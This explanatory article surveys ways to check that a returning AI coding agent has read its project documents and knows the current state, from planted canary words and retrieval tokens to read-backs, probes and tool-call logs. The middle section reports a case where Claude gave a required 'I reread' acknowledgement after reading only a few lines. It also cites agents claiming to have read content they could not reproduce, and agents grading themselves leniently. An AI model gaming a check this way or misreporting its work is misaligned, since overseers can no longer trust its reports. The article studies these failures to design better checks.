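# Checking that an AI agent has read its documents and knows the project state before it resumes work

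## What an agent knows when it resumes work

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands over many steps, often with nobody watching each one. Developers now give agents projects that last for days or weeks, so an agent has to return to the same project over many working sessions. Each time, it starts from written material, such as project files, notes and summaries of earlier work. The person in charge often wants proof that the agent has taken in this material before it changes anything. People have devised several kinds of check for this, and they disagree about how much a pass proves.

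### How an agent comes back to a project

An agent's model keeps nothing from one request to the next. A program around it, the harness, supplies the tools, loads files and records what happens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a text containing standing instructions, a list of tools, the current directory and the person's request. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back, repeating this until the model returns an answer. When the person replies, the harness sends the whole history again with the reply at the end.

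The model's only information about the project is the text in the agent's context. Rapoport (2026) writes in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* that an unread file does not exist for the model.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a session is a saved conversation tied to a project directory. A new session contains nothing from the old conversation. Anthropic's engineers call this the core challenge of long-running agents, in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. A person can also reopen an old session, which Soldani (2026) describes as "rehydration" in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. The harness reloads the saved conversation but uses the current settings, available models and repository (the project's files and their change history). An agent in a reopened week-old session therefore has a detailed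 account of the project, but the project may have changed since.

Some files enter the context without any action by the agent. The main ones are instruction files, which hold standing project rules and have names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Anthropic says that Claude Code launches by loading every CLAUDE.md in the working directory and the directories above it. It also loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to notes the agent has written for itself. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex collects AGENTS.md files once per run, from the project's root down to the current directory, and by default stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB.

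Most other documents stay on disk until the agent opens them. A small difference in wording can determine whether the harness loads a document automatically. If a CLAUDE.md file contains an import line for AGENTS.md, the harness loads both files. Anthropic warns that when CLAUDE.md instead tells the agent in an English sentence to read AGENTS.md, the file is loaded only if the agent decides to open it. The same is true of an instruction like "read the status file first", so a project owner who writes one has reason to wonder whether the agent complied.

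An agent can also lose text during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach that limit in a single turn. The harness then replaces the long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue, a process called compaction. According to Anthropic, Claude Code follows the summary with fresh copies of up to five files that the agent had read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. For a file longer than 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), it provides only the path. An agent that has read twenty documents may therefore have the full text of five or fewer an hour later, and only what the summary kept of the rest.

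A person also can't always see what survived compaction. According to Bolin, Codex's current method returns an encrypted item that stands in for the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. A developer writing on slhck.info stopped relying on compaction in Claude Code because they found no easy way to tell which assumptions had survived.

That developer used a written note instead. A status file records what has been done, what the team decided and what comes next. A handoff note is a status file written at the end of one session for the agent that takes over. The notes on slhck.info restate the original goal, summarise the finished work, point to the important files and give the next steps. They also list "undocumented gotchas", which are dead ends and constraints that the agent discovered and that are not recorded in the code.

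*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much such text helps a successor agent. The study interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had successors continue from the frozen repository. Some successors got only the repository. Those that also got the first agent's full event record, or notes made from it, needed 20 to 59 per cent fewer steps at the median. The share of tasks solved rose less. The full record added 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the successor model, and the notes produced a statistically significant gain for only one of the three models. So the text mostly saves the successor from having to rediscover what the first agent had learned. The study's prompts also told successors to treat the text as historical evidence and inspect the repository before relying on it, which is sensible because a written record can go out of date. *Coding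 agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, advises deleting obsolete notes because, it says, stale instructions mislead every future session.

The harness also keeps a tool-call log, which lists each tool the agent used and what it returned. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result in a plain-text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The log does not depend on the agent's later account of what it read, which may be mistaken.

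### An invented example: the booking service

Suppose a small company runs an online booking service. The project has 20 documents, including an instruction file, which the harness loads at launch, and a status file, which the agent has to open itself.

The status file contains three facts that a returning agent should know. The retry limit is 7, meaning the service repeats a failed request up to 7 times before giving up, while most projects use 3. The team dropped a caching scheme, which kept copies of recent results to answer faster, because it caused double bookings. The next step is a table migration, which changes the structure of one of the database's tables.

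A colleague has run that migration since the last session, but nobody has updated the status file. An agent that recalls the file perfectly will therefore name the wrong next step.

### What a check may be meant to show

In a challenge-response check, a person or program poses a challenge to the agent and compares the reply with what a prepared agent would say. In computer security, these checks usually serve to establish identity. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), for example, uses one to help websites tell AI agents from simpler bots. The verifier sends a public challenge, keeps the material for judging the answer private, and returns a yes or no.

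Checks on a returning agent are mostly less formal. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to summarise its current instructions and checking whether it echoes the right files in the right order. Soldani has a new session continue from a handoff note and expects it to say, before the person adds anything, what is done and the evidence for it, which decision is blocking progress, and what the next check is and what passing it would prove.

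In the definition, "prepared" can mean either having read the documents or knowing the project's current state. At the booking service, the status file still lists the migration as the next step, although it has already run. A checker who takes the correct answer from that file will pass an agent that repeats it and fail an agent that correctly says the migration has run.

Problems arise when people use one check to establish several things at once. There are at least five things they may want to establish, and an agent can fail on any of them.

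| What the check may be meant to show | How it can fail at the booking service |
|---|---|
| The text reached the agent | The agent never opened the status file, or compaction left only its path |
| The agent can recall the text | The file is in the context, but the agent gives the retry limit as 3 |
| The agent can draw the right consequence from it | The agent knows why the team dropped caching, yet proposes the same cache when someone wants a faster calendar |
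| The text is still true of the project | The agent reports the migration as the next step, exactly as written, after the colleague has run it |
| The agent acts on the text | The agent gives the limit as 7 in its reply and then writes 3 into a new module |

Research on agents' memory suggests that these gaps are real. Most of it studies memory systems, which are programs that store notes from earlier work and later insert them into the model's context. Very little of it studies checks made before an agent resumes work. Applying the results to such checks is an inference, but a plausible one, since in both settings someone gives a model text in the hope that it will affect what the model does.

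An agent can have a record in its context and still not benefit from it. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), the agent may overlook the record, misjudge its scope, or apply an old strategy where the conditions no longer hold. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) measured how often agents use the notes they are given. An AI judge reviewed 8,000 recorded attempts at programming tasks by agents with memory systems, comparing each inserted note with what the agent already had in view and with what it did next. Most notes were irrelevant to the task. Agents left between 51 and 80 per cent of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. Some of this was harmless, because in two of the three systems most insertions repeated text that the agent could still see, and an agent does not need to use the same hint twice. Even so, a check that establishes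 only that the status file arrived does not show that the agent will use it correctly.

Recall is also a poor guide to whether an agent can apply what it recalls. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) compares published memory systems with BRIDGE, a deliberately simple one that looks up stored text and passes it to the model. BRIDGE did as well as the others on three standard recall benchmarks. When agents had to act on their memories, the systems' results differed, and agents using BRIDGE failed to apply rules it had retrieved. Presenting the same rules more clearly closed most of the gap, so the fault was not in the lookup. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent had a stored memory that a user dislikes cooking for a date because the preparation and cleaning up are overwhelming. The agent avoided proposing a home-cooked meal, but one of the alternatives it offered was a relaxed cooking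 class. It followed the constraint but missed the reason for it, much as an agent at the booking service might avoid the old cache but build another with the same flaw.

An agent can't tell whether a document is still true by reading it carefully, because the answer lies in the project. Rapoport, a researcher at the security company Backslash, let Claude Code read a configuration file in which the login requirement was off, switched the requirement on without telling the agent, and then asked for production settings built from that file. With each of the two models tested, the agent wrote the login requirement as off in 10 runs out of 12. In control runs, where nothing changed in between, it never wrote a wrong value. The samples are small, Backslash sells security products, and Rapoport reports that the rates vary from batch to batch. But the agents that went wrong had remembered the file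 correctly, so they would have passed a recall test just before the request.

Soldani observes that an agent's correct recital of its project rules shows only that the file loaded, and that someone who cares about a particular rule should ask for what it forbids and see what the agent does. An agent can also act correctly without having read its documents. At the booking service, an agent that inspected the database before changing it would find the new table structure and skip the migration, even if it had never opened the status file. That may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid running the migration twice. Inspecting the database would not help with the caching scheme, because an abandoned idea may leave no trace in the code, and the reason for abandoning it may exist only in the status file.

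### Four approaches

There are four approaches to checking that an agent has read its documents and knows the project state. The first is to plant a word or an instruction in the documents and look for it in the agent's output. The second is to ask the agent questions, or have it restate in its own words where the work stands and what it will do next. The third, used by people who don't trust the agent's answers at all, is to check the tool-call log to see which files it opened. The fourth is to compare the notes with the actual state of the work and watch the agent's first actions.

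Many practitioners combine approaches. OpenAI's advice on instruction files includes asking Codex for a summary and checking its log to see which files it loaded. Soldani combines a question about the rules, a check of the list of loaded files and a test of an important rule. Few people who favour one approach have argued directly with those who favour another, so most of their disagreement is clear only when their arguments are compared.

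## The case for planted words and fixed replies

Planting a word takes the least effort of the four approaches. In an online discussion about instruction files, a programmer described a friend who tells Claude to always call him "Mr Tinkleberry". When Claude stops using the name consistently, the friend concludes that it is no longer paying attention to the instructions in CLAUDE.md. Developers call a planted word or instruction like this a canary, after the birds that coal miners carried as an early warning of gas.

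A canary takes one line to set up, and a person can check it at a glance or have a short script look for the word. Checking a project summary takes judgment, because someone has to know what a good summary would contain and decide whether the agent's wording matches it. A canary can also be very hard to guess. There are about 209 billion eight-letter strings, so an agent that hasn't seen the right one has almost no chance of producing it, whereas it could easily guess that the booking service's retry limit is 7 without reading the status file.

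The three common designs differ in where the agent gets the expected words. In a standing habit, the agent's instruction file tells it to do something odd in every reply, such as use a silly name. A retrieval token is a string that appears only in the document the person wants to check the agent has read. A fixed acknowledgement is a sentence, such as "I reread the file", that the agent must output after reading. The request itself contains this sentence, so an agent can produce it without opening any file.

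### A name in every reply

*The Canary Trick*, a post by AgentsRoom, which sells software for supervising several agents at once, recommends adding a line to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that tells the agent to begin every response with the name "Felix". If the name goes missing, the post advises rereading the last couple of replies with suspicion and starting a new session with only the files, goal and decisions the agent needs. SkillsIndex's *Canary Markers* recommends doing the same with a fixed phrase.

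This is useful when an agent returns to a project, because instruction files can fail to load without any error. If the owner of the booking service starts Claude Code one folder too high, it won't load the project's CLAUDE.md at launch. The owner can notice the mistake when "Felix" is missing from the first reply, before the agent has changed anything. If the word is there, the file loaded and the agent followed at least one line of it.

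Failing this test is good evidence that an agent neglected its instructions, but passing is weaker evidence that it will follow the other lines. Another programmer in the Tinkleberry discussion had more faith in a pass, and compared the trick to the concert contract of the rock band Van Halen, which demanded M&M's with no brown ones. The programmer reasoned that someone who complies with such an odd request has probably complied with the important ones too. Brown M&M's backstage are a good sign that the promoter didn't read the contract carefully, but their absence shows less, and a pass from an agent shows less still. A promoter has to read through the contract to find the clause, while the harness gives the model the whole instruction file at once, and the model can then follow some lines and neglect others.

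This happened at Inferal, which runs its code reviews, email drafts and scheduling through Claude. According to Inferal's *Why AI Agents Ignore Your Instructions*, Claude read a 400-line AGENTS.md file and then ignored about half of it. It ran a standard command where the rules required the company's own version, left out a required prefix, and created files that the rules prohibited. An agent could say "Felix" every time and still break rules in this way.

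AgentsRoom also claims that the canary gives early warning, because the name usually disappears a turn or two before the agent starts inventing files or decisions. The post contains no measurements to support this. It credits developers such as Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw, with popularising the technique, but doesn't quote him or cite anything he has written about it. Canaries were useful in mines because gas harmed them before it harmed the miners, but the name could well outlast the rules that matter. Starting a reply with one name is about the easiest instruction an agent can have, and each earlier reply in its context gives it another example to copy.

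One critic in the discussion called the Tinkleberry trick a cute hack and said good engineering would provide a clear signal of whether the model was still on track. That is a fair complaint about the tools, but a harness can at most list the files it loaded. It can't show which instructions the model is currently following, so an odd name is a reasonable stopgap.

### A string found only in the file

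A retrieval token gives firmer evidence about a narrower question, which is whether a particular piece of text reached the agent. Developers use one to find out whether a harness really loads the files it is supposed to load. In May 2026, a developer with the username AceHack wanted to know this about a folder of rule files. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code loads such files at the start of a session, but the project had been relying on the documentation without checking. AceHack (2026), in *test(.claude/rules): canary for harness-native auto-load empirical test*, set up a test with these steps:

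1. Put a file in the rules folder that contains a long, unique string.
2. Restart Claude Code, so that nothing remains from the earlier conversation.
3. Ask the new session for the string, without mentioning the file.

If the agent can give the planted string without opening anything, the harness loaded the file. If the agent has to open the file first, automatic loading doesn't work in that setup, and the project would need its own tool for finding its rules. A standing habit would be a less clear test, because an agent might have the instruction in its context and not follow it.

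The test can still give a false pass. An agent that doesn't know the string may find it by searching the project, so the tester has to check whether it used a tool. The string must also appear nowhere else. AceHack's description of the change, stored in the project's history, repeats the string in full, so an agent that had read that history could pass even if the harness had never loaded the rules folder.

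*Agent Skill Implementation* applies the same method on a larger scale. Skills are folders of instructions and reference files that help an agent with a kind of task, and more than 25 platforms support them in some form. The project provides 17 test skills with phrases such as CARDINAL-ZEBRA-7742 planted in particular files. A tester can work out what the platform loaded, and when, by asking the model which phrases are in its context. Dachary Carey, who studies how agents use documentation, lists the project on her page *ai research* and describes it as a way to test platforms without relying on the model's self-reports.

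A planted rule, like a planted string, can test whether an agent has read a file. In an exercise from a course by the web development company Vercel, students add an instruction about commits (saved changes) to AGENTS.md that the agent couldn't infer from the code. If the agent follows the instruction, it almost certainly got it from the file. The test is also close to how a project owner would want to use the file anyway. But a failure is harder to interpret than a missing string, because the agent may have received the rule and ignored it.

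### The Agent Reading Test

All these tests check whether a file arrived. *Designing an agent reading test* (Carey, 2026) describes a more ambitious use of tokens, to measure how much of a document arrived. Carey's Agent Reading Test, published in April 2026, gives an agent tasks on ten web pages, each built around a way that agents lose content in practice. Long pages, for example, have tokens at increasing depth, so if the harness cuts off the text, the agent can report only the tokens above the cut. Other tokens are in sections that a reader opens by clicking tabs.

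The test has 20 points, 16 for tokens and 4 for the quality of the agent's task answers. A scoring form compares the reported tokens with a known list. A person marks the answers, deciding for instance whether a setting given as "pool_size = 10" matches the reference. Carey set the difficulty so that at least some agents would show each kind of failure, and thought no agent at the time was likely to get full marks.

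The agent doesn't grade itself, because Carey found that agents were bad at it. When she showed them a rubric and asked whether they had met it, they tended to find a way to say yes. She tried asking for descriptions instead of scores, and then presenting the exercise as a diagnosis of the documentation, but each improvement exposed another source of error. She concluded that agents' reports about themselves can only be so accurate, and that a test should be designed with that limit in mind.

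Agents also aren't told to look for the tokens, because an agent that recognises a test may retry failed pages, look for other ways to fetch them or scan the text more carefully than usual. Carey compares this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because someone is observing them. Unlike false reporting, this problem can't be fixed by better reporting, because the agent really does the extra reading. She instead makes the test less obvious by asking the agent ordinary questions about the documentation. The same advice would apply to a status file. If the owner says "find the secret word in this file", an agent can search for anything that looks like a secret word and ignore the rest.

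But an agent can lose a token and still have all the information it needs. Some harnesses have a second model fetch a page and pass only a summary to the main agent. That summary may include every fact the task requires but drop a meaningless string, and the agent then fails a check on material it knows, which is a false alarm. Carey came across these summarising layers while designing the test, and responded by having a person compare the results with the correct answers. An agent that has the substance without the tokens can also earn some of the four points for answers. But the other 16 points depend on tokens, so the total mostly measures whether the original text reached the agent.

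For some purposes, it is right to measure whether the agent read the file itself. A summary of the booking service's status file might keep the next step but drop the reason for abandoning the cache. If the planted word were missing from the agent's reply, the owner would have reason to think the agent had worked from something other than the file.

Carey finds the pattern of missing tokens more informative than the score. Two agents can both score 12, one because it missed the content in tabs and the other because it saw nothing past the 40K mark on a long page. The first agent needs a page without tabs, and the second needs shorter pages.

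Cut-offs like this are common and hard to predict. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Testing Index*, which collects measurements of how platforms fetch web pages, gives a limit of about 100 kilobytes of text for Anthropic's Claude API. In Cursor, a coding tool, the limit ranged from 28 to more than 240 kilobytes and varied widely between sessions. GitHub Copilot sometimes retrieved a whole page and sometimes only the excerpts it ranked as most relevant. An agent that receives excerpts may see a token at the bottom of a page without having received the middle. These measurements cover web pages, and agents usually read project files with a different tool, but that tool can also return only part of a file, as one Claude Code user discovered.

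### The agent that reread ten lines

The user tells the story in *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They wanted to know whether Claude would follow its rules better if it saw them again from time to time. So they set up a hook (automation that the harness runs at certain moments) that intermittently told Claude to reread CLAUDE2.md, a file of coding rules.

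The user had made the wording stricter over time. At first they only told Claude to read the file. They later added that it must do so before anything else, then even if it had read the file recently, and finally that it must make an actual tool call. Under the final version, having the file in context did not count, and Claude must never claim the file was already there. After reading the file, Claude had to output exactly "I reread CLAUDE2.md".

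In one conversation Claude did all of this but read only the start of the file. It used a setting in the file-reading tool that limits how many lines are returned, and its partial reads covered 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines. The user says Claude skipped four-fifths of the file. If that refers to the 30-line reads, the file had about 150 lines, and the shortest read covered about a thirtieth of it. Claude still output the required sentence, and the user didn't notice the partial reads at the time.

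When asked about it afterwards, Claude said it had "optimized against the check, not against the thing the check exists to verify". This describes what happened well, but is weak evidence of why, since a model asked to explain its earlier behaviour may just produce a plausible story. The sequence of events is more helpful. The trouble began when the hook fired twice in a row, with almost nothing happening in between. Claude read the whole file the first time and took a shortcut the second time. The user guesses that Claude treated the second read as unnecessary, and that the shortcut then became a habit. They compare it to the normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way unsafe practices spread in an organisation when nothing bad happens straight away.

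Several commenters thought Claude had behaved reasonably. One argued that an agent constantly has to decide what deserves its attention, and that a string of unexplained MUSTs and ALWAYSes looks like "pointy-haired boss nonsense". As an employee, this commenter would probably have skimmed the first few lines, found no explanation and skipped the rest. They would have called it misalignment if the user had explained that lives depended on reading everything and Claude had still stopped early. Another said it was predictable that Claude would not properly follow a ritual of saying "I read this", because it could not connect the ritual to any practical purpose. Others disagreed, and one wrote that an agent with doubts about its instructions should say so and ask for an explanation.

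It's also unclear how much harm the shortcut did. The user replaced the coding rules with an analogy about Claude putting peanuts in a recipe for someone with a deadly allergy. A commenter pointed out that the user never showed that the actual code got worse. Claude had read the full file earlier in the conversation, so reading it again straight afterwards may have added nothing.

Whichever side was right about Claude's conduct, though, the acknowledgement didn't show how much Claude had read, because the sentence was the same after 5 lines as it would have been after 150. This was a false pass, in which an agent passes a check without having done or learned what the check was meant to confirm. The case is one user's account of one conversation, so it can't show how often agents do this. But other observations also suggest that agents' claims to have read something in full are unreliable.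 Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Cursor's Web Fetch Behavior, Cursor-interpreted* records a model reporting that a page was complete when the text had stopped partway through the references. In tests of Windsurf Cascade, another coding agent, Agent Ecosystem Testing found that agents could claim to have read content that they struggled to reproduce.

The user now tells Claude not to truncate its reads, explains what the rereading is for, and has Claude grade its own compliance and try again if the grade is low. Explaining the purpose fits the commenters' diagnosis, and lets Claude skip a second read that would be pointless and say so. Self-grading looks less promising, because Carey's agents readily gave themselves good grades.

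A retrieval token would have caught the partial reads. Each time the hook fires, it could write a new random string on the last line of CLAUDE2.md and require Claude to reply with it instead of the fixed sentence. A 30-line read would not reach the string. The string has to change each time, or Claude could copy it from the first full reading. Claude could still pass the check by reading only the last line. The user could scatter several strings through the file to prevent this, but that would complicate the check and fill the rules with text unrelated to coding.

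One commenter had the impression that ChatGPT models, unlike Claude, tend to look for ways to show they have followed every instruction, whether or not it matters to the task. If this impression is right, the agents most inclined to show compliance would keep using planted words the longest, but this would be little evidence of how they treat the rest of the file.

### Where to put the word

Suppose the booking service's status file has 120 lines. The owner adds a first line that tells the agent to mention a walrus in its opening reply. The retry limit is on line 70, the abandoned caching scheme on line 85 and the table migration on line 110. The agent reads only the first 30 lines, mentions a walrus and starts work. Because it never saw line 70, it sets the retry limit in a new module to the usual 3. The owner could tell from the reply that the agent had opened the file, but not how much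 of it the agent had read.

The owner could instead put a random string on line 70, next to the retry limit, and ask the agent for the string. A correct reply would be good evidence that the tool returned that line. It would not show that the agent had noticed the retry limit, or that it would use 7 in the new module. The owner could test this more directly by asking for the retry limit itself. The agent could guess 7 more easily than a random string, but it also needs to know the limit.

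A string beside the migration on line 110 would have another weakness, because the agent would return it correctly whether or not the colleague had run the migration.

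## The case for questions and read-backs

The owner of the booking service can ask the agent for the retry limit. This is a probe, a question whose answer should depend on the project's documents or history. The owner can also ask for a read-back, in which the agent restates in its own words where the work stands and what it will do next. Both are harder to judge than a canary. The argument for them is that the reply shows how the agent understands the project, which is what the owner is worried about. An agent that mentions a walrus could still misunderstand the cache. If the agent writes that the team dropped caching because it was too slow, the owner can see the mistake and correct it in one sentence.

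When the agent starts editing, its summary and any reply from the owner are still in its context. Corrections can then guide the work, but uncorrected errors also remain, and an agent that has written "the retry limit is 3" may well go on using 3. A read-back shows how the agent interpreted the text, whereas a log can only show which text it received, and the owner sees this before any misreading has affected the work.

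It matters that the agent uses its own words. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to summarise its instructions and expects it to quote items from the file, which is enough to show that the file loaded. But an agent could quote the line about the abandoned cache and still propose a cache when someone wants a faster calendar. If the owner asks what the line rules out for today's task, the agent has to connect the line to the task, and the owner can see whether it has done so correctly.

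### Reading, restating and waiting

*Session Handoff*, a guide for people who use command-line agents, contains a typical read-back prompt. It takes the agent through four steps:

1. Read the handoff note from the last session.
2. Summarise the current state of the work.
3. Say what it will work on next.
4. Write no code until the person has confirmed the plan.

Suppose the agent at the booking service replies that the retry limit is 7, that the team dropped caching because of double bookings, and that it will now run the table migration. It has read the status file correctly. But if the owner knows that a colleague has already run the migration, they can say so before the agent touches the database, and the read-back will have exposed an error in the file. An owner who hadn't heard about the migration would approve the plan, so the check depends on what the owner knows.

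The fourth step, waiting for review, provides most of the protection, but published procedures differ on it. In *Running an AI Agent Implementation Planning Session*, a developer tells the agent to read the handoff document, share a short summary of what it understood and any questions, and pause for review. Asking for questions is a sensible addition because it gives the agent an easy way to report a gap it might otherwise fill with a guess. *Session Handoff* includes the wait in its prompt for Claude Code, but its shorter prompt for Codex asks only for the summary and the next task.

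*Agent Session Resume*, a published skill for picking up old sessions, deliberately omits the wait for approval. The agent must read the full record of the earlier session, in chunks if necessary, and sort every task into done, partially done or not done. It must never summarise from filenames alone. It then reports a summary, the status of the tasks and its next action, and continues immediately unless something blocks it. This suits a person who leaves an agent running overnight and would lose hours if it stopped for approval. But unless that person is watching, they will read the summary only after the agent has acted on it.

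A project can also use the level of risk to decide whether an agent must wait for a person. gzkit's *Agent Session Handoff Obligations*, a set of rules for agents on one software project, requires a returning agent to acknowledge how old the handoff note is, how many earlier notes it follows and what the first step is. The agent can then resume by itself if the note is recent, but a person must verify a note more than 72 hours old.

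Nobody seems to have measured how much damage a read-back prevents, but *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, includes a mistake that a read-back could have caught. A user asked an agent to update a README file, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. If the agent had first said it was going to install something, the user could have stopped it before the first command.

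The closest experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), tested pauses during a task. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents that did everyday jobs such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked being able to check the work only at the end. One said that if the agent had stopped earlier, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were". Checking every step was no better, and another participant would rather have done the job personally. The researchers then built a model that places pauses where they should save the most time, weighing the time each interruption takes against the time needed to redo work. In a test with 48 people, 81 per cent preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54 per cent less time. A read-back is a pause before the first step, so it can catch a misunderstanding the agent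 already has but not a mistake it makes later.

*Session Handoff* estimates that loading a note costs one to three cents, compared with 20 to 50 cents for an agent to rediscover the same information. The owner's attention matters more than these small sums, and a vague or rambling summary wastes it.

Telling the agent what to include makes its replies more likely to be usable. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents rewrote their replies at 256 points in collaborations with users. With no extra instruction, 52 per cent of the replies failed. Reminding the agent that the user had seen only the messages between them made little difference, and 50 per cent still failed. The failure rate fell to 43 per cent when the agent also got a list of what the reply must contain: an answer to the latest message, what was done, the result, the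 next step, where to check the evidence, and a definition of every name the user hadn't seen. These were ordinary replies during work, but the list would suit a read-back almost unchanged. At that failure rate, the owner would still get many poor read-backs.

### Pilots and hospital doctors

Aviation has relied on read-backs for decades. The FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015), part of the US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, tells them to repeat altitudes, headings and runway assignments to the controller "as a means of mutual verification". The FAA says this reduces errors from numbers that the pilot misheard and from numbers that were wrong in the first place. The second kind of error occurs in the booking service's migration, where the agent accurately repeats a faulty note and the owner notices the fault.

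Hospitals use a similar step when one doctor takes over patients from another. In the I-PASS handoff programme, the doctor who is leaving explains how ill the patient is, sums up the case, lists the tasks still to do and says what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then restates what they have heard, a step called "synthesis by receiver". *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals, before and after they adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Handoffs took no longer than before. These figures reflect the whole programme, which also included training, observation by senior staff and standard written notes, so they can't show how much the read-back contributed. *Implementation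 of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 hospitals and also measures only the programme as a whole. The share of handoffs with a good synthesis by the receiver rose from 31 to 83 per cent, and doctors reported 47 per cent fewer harmful events caused by handoffs. Several of the researchers have a financial stake in a company that sells I-PASS training.

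### Four kinds of question

A read-back usefully shows what the agent considers worth mentioning, but its omissions are hard to interpret. If the summary doesn't mention caching, the agent may have missed that part of the file or thought it irrelevant to a table migration.

Agents leave out a lot of what they are told. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents interview a simulated customer about a database tool and then write down the requirements. Across all the runs, the customer disclosed 4,122 facts, and the agents left 874 of them, or 21 per cent, out of the final documents. In one run the agent recorded 82 per cent of the facts it was supposed to find but omitted the limits on response time, which were among the conditions for accepting the finished system. An owner skimming that document would have found it thorough. The study recommends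 that a person review the requirements before the agent builds anything.

Direct questions deal with omissions because the agent has to say something about each subject. Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) sorts such questions into four types. Factory, which sells a coding agent, devised the questions to test what an agent still knows after compaction. An agent that returns to a project through a handoff note is in a similar position, so the types carry over easily. The questions below adapt these types to the booking service.

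| Type of probe | What it tests | Question at the booking service | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Whether a specific fact survived | What is the retry limit? | 7 |
| Artifact | Whether the agent knows which files it worked on | Which files did we change when we removed the cache, and how? | The files and edits in the project's change history |
| Continuation | Whether the agent can carry on with the task | What should we do next? | The step after the table migration, which has already run |
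| Decision | Whether the reasoning behind a choice survived | What did we decide about caching, and why? | To drop it, because it caused double bookings |

An agent can do well on one type of question and badly on another. It may remember that the limit is 7 without knowing why the team dropped the cache, and only the decision question would reveal this. A question's wording can also give away part of the answer. "Why did we abandon caching?" reveals that caching was abandoned, while "What did we decide about caching?" reveals only that there was a decision. An agent can answer some questions without the documents, so a correct answer to one of these is weaker evidence that it has read them.

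### What Factory found

Factory tested its questions on 36,611 messages from real programming sessions, whose users had agreed to take part in research. The history needed compaction at hundreds of points in these sessions. At each one, Factory applied three compaction methods to the same history and then asked the agent four questions, one of each type.

Factory's own method keeps a running summary with fixed sections for the goal, changed files, decisions and next steps, and merges new material into it. Anthropic's method also keeps a structured summary but rewrites all of it each time. OpenAI's produces a compressed record that people can't read. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, graded the answers with six scores from 0 to 5 and was not shown which method produced them.

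| Method | Overall | Accuracy | Awareness of current state | File tracking | Completeness | Continuity | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 3.70 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 2.45 | 4.44 | 3.80 | 4.99 |
| Anthropic | 3.44 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.33 | 4.37 | 3.67 | 4.95 |
| OpenAI | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.64 | 2.19 | 4.37 | 3.77 | 4.92 |

Factory was comparing its own product with those of rivals, and its own scored highest. The lead is small, and Factory gives no margins of error, though it reports that the differences held across types of task and lengths of session. The overall scores also don't match Factory's description of them as the plain average of the six other scores. Averaging the published columns gives 3.96, 3.77 and 3.72, which keeps the order the same but reduces Factory's lead over OpenAI from 0.35 to about 0.24. The reason may be that each type of question had its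 own grading rubric, so some scores counted more often than others.

All three methods scored almost full marks for following instructions and well over 4 for completeness, but their accuracy was lower and varied more. For a returning agent, this shared pattern matters more than the ranking, because it means that a fluent, well-organised read-back is only weak evidence that the content is accurate.

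Every method scored lowest on file tracking, at 2.19 to 2.45. Even Factory's summary, which has a section for files, did little better than the others. Factory suggests keeping a separate index of files instead of relying on a summary. At the booking service, the agent could use the project's history to look up which files it had changed, but not which files it had only read.

In one of Factory's examples, a session had begun with a login failure. After compaction, Factory asked the agent for the original error, including its code and the address where it occurred. With Factory's method, the agent gave both and scored 4.8. With Anthropic's, it gave the code but not the address and scored 3.9. With OpenAI's, it said only that login had been failing and that some configuration problems had needed fixing. That answer included neither detail but scored 3.2, above the 3 that Factory's scale defines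 as adequate with minor issues. An owner who set the pass mark at 3 would therefore let this agent start work.

### Writing down the right answers first

The judge in Factory's study received the correct answer only when one was available. Without the correct answer, a judge can assess whether a reply is clear and plausible but may not notice that it is wrong. The remedy is an answer key, a list of correct answers fixed before the agent replies and without its help. If the owner decides what counts as correct after reading a confident reply, the reply is likely to influence the decision.

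An owner could start with a well-organised handoff note and take one question from each section that matters to the day's work. gzkit's */gz-session-handoff* requires seven sections in every note: the current state, important context, decisions, next steps, unfinished business, checks for the next agent to run, and files produced. The decisions section must include the reasons and the alternatives that the team rejected. The expected answer about the next step should come from the project itself, though, because an answer key copied from the status file would contain the same mistake about the migration.

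Writing down likely wrong answers also helps. If the agent answers 3 to the question about the retry limit, that suggests it is relying on what most projects do. Answering "it was too slow" to the question about caching suggests that it knows about the decision but has invented the reason.

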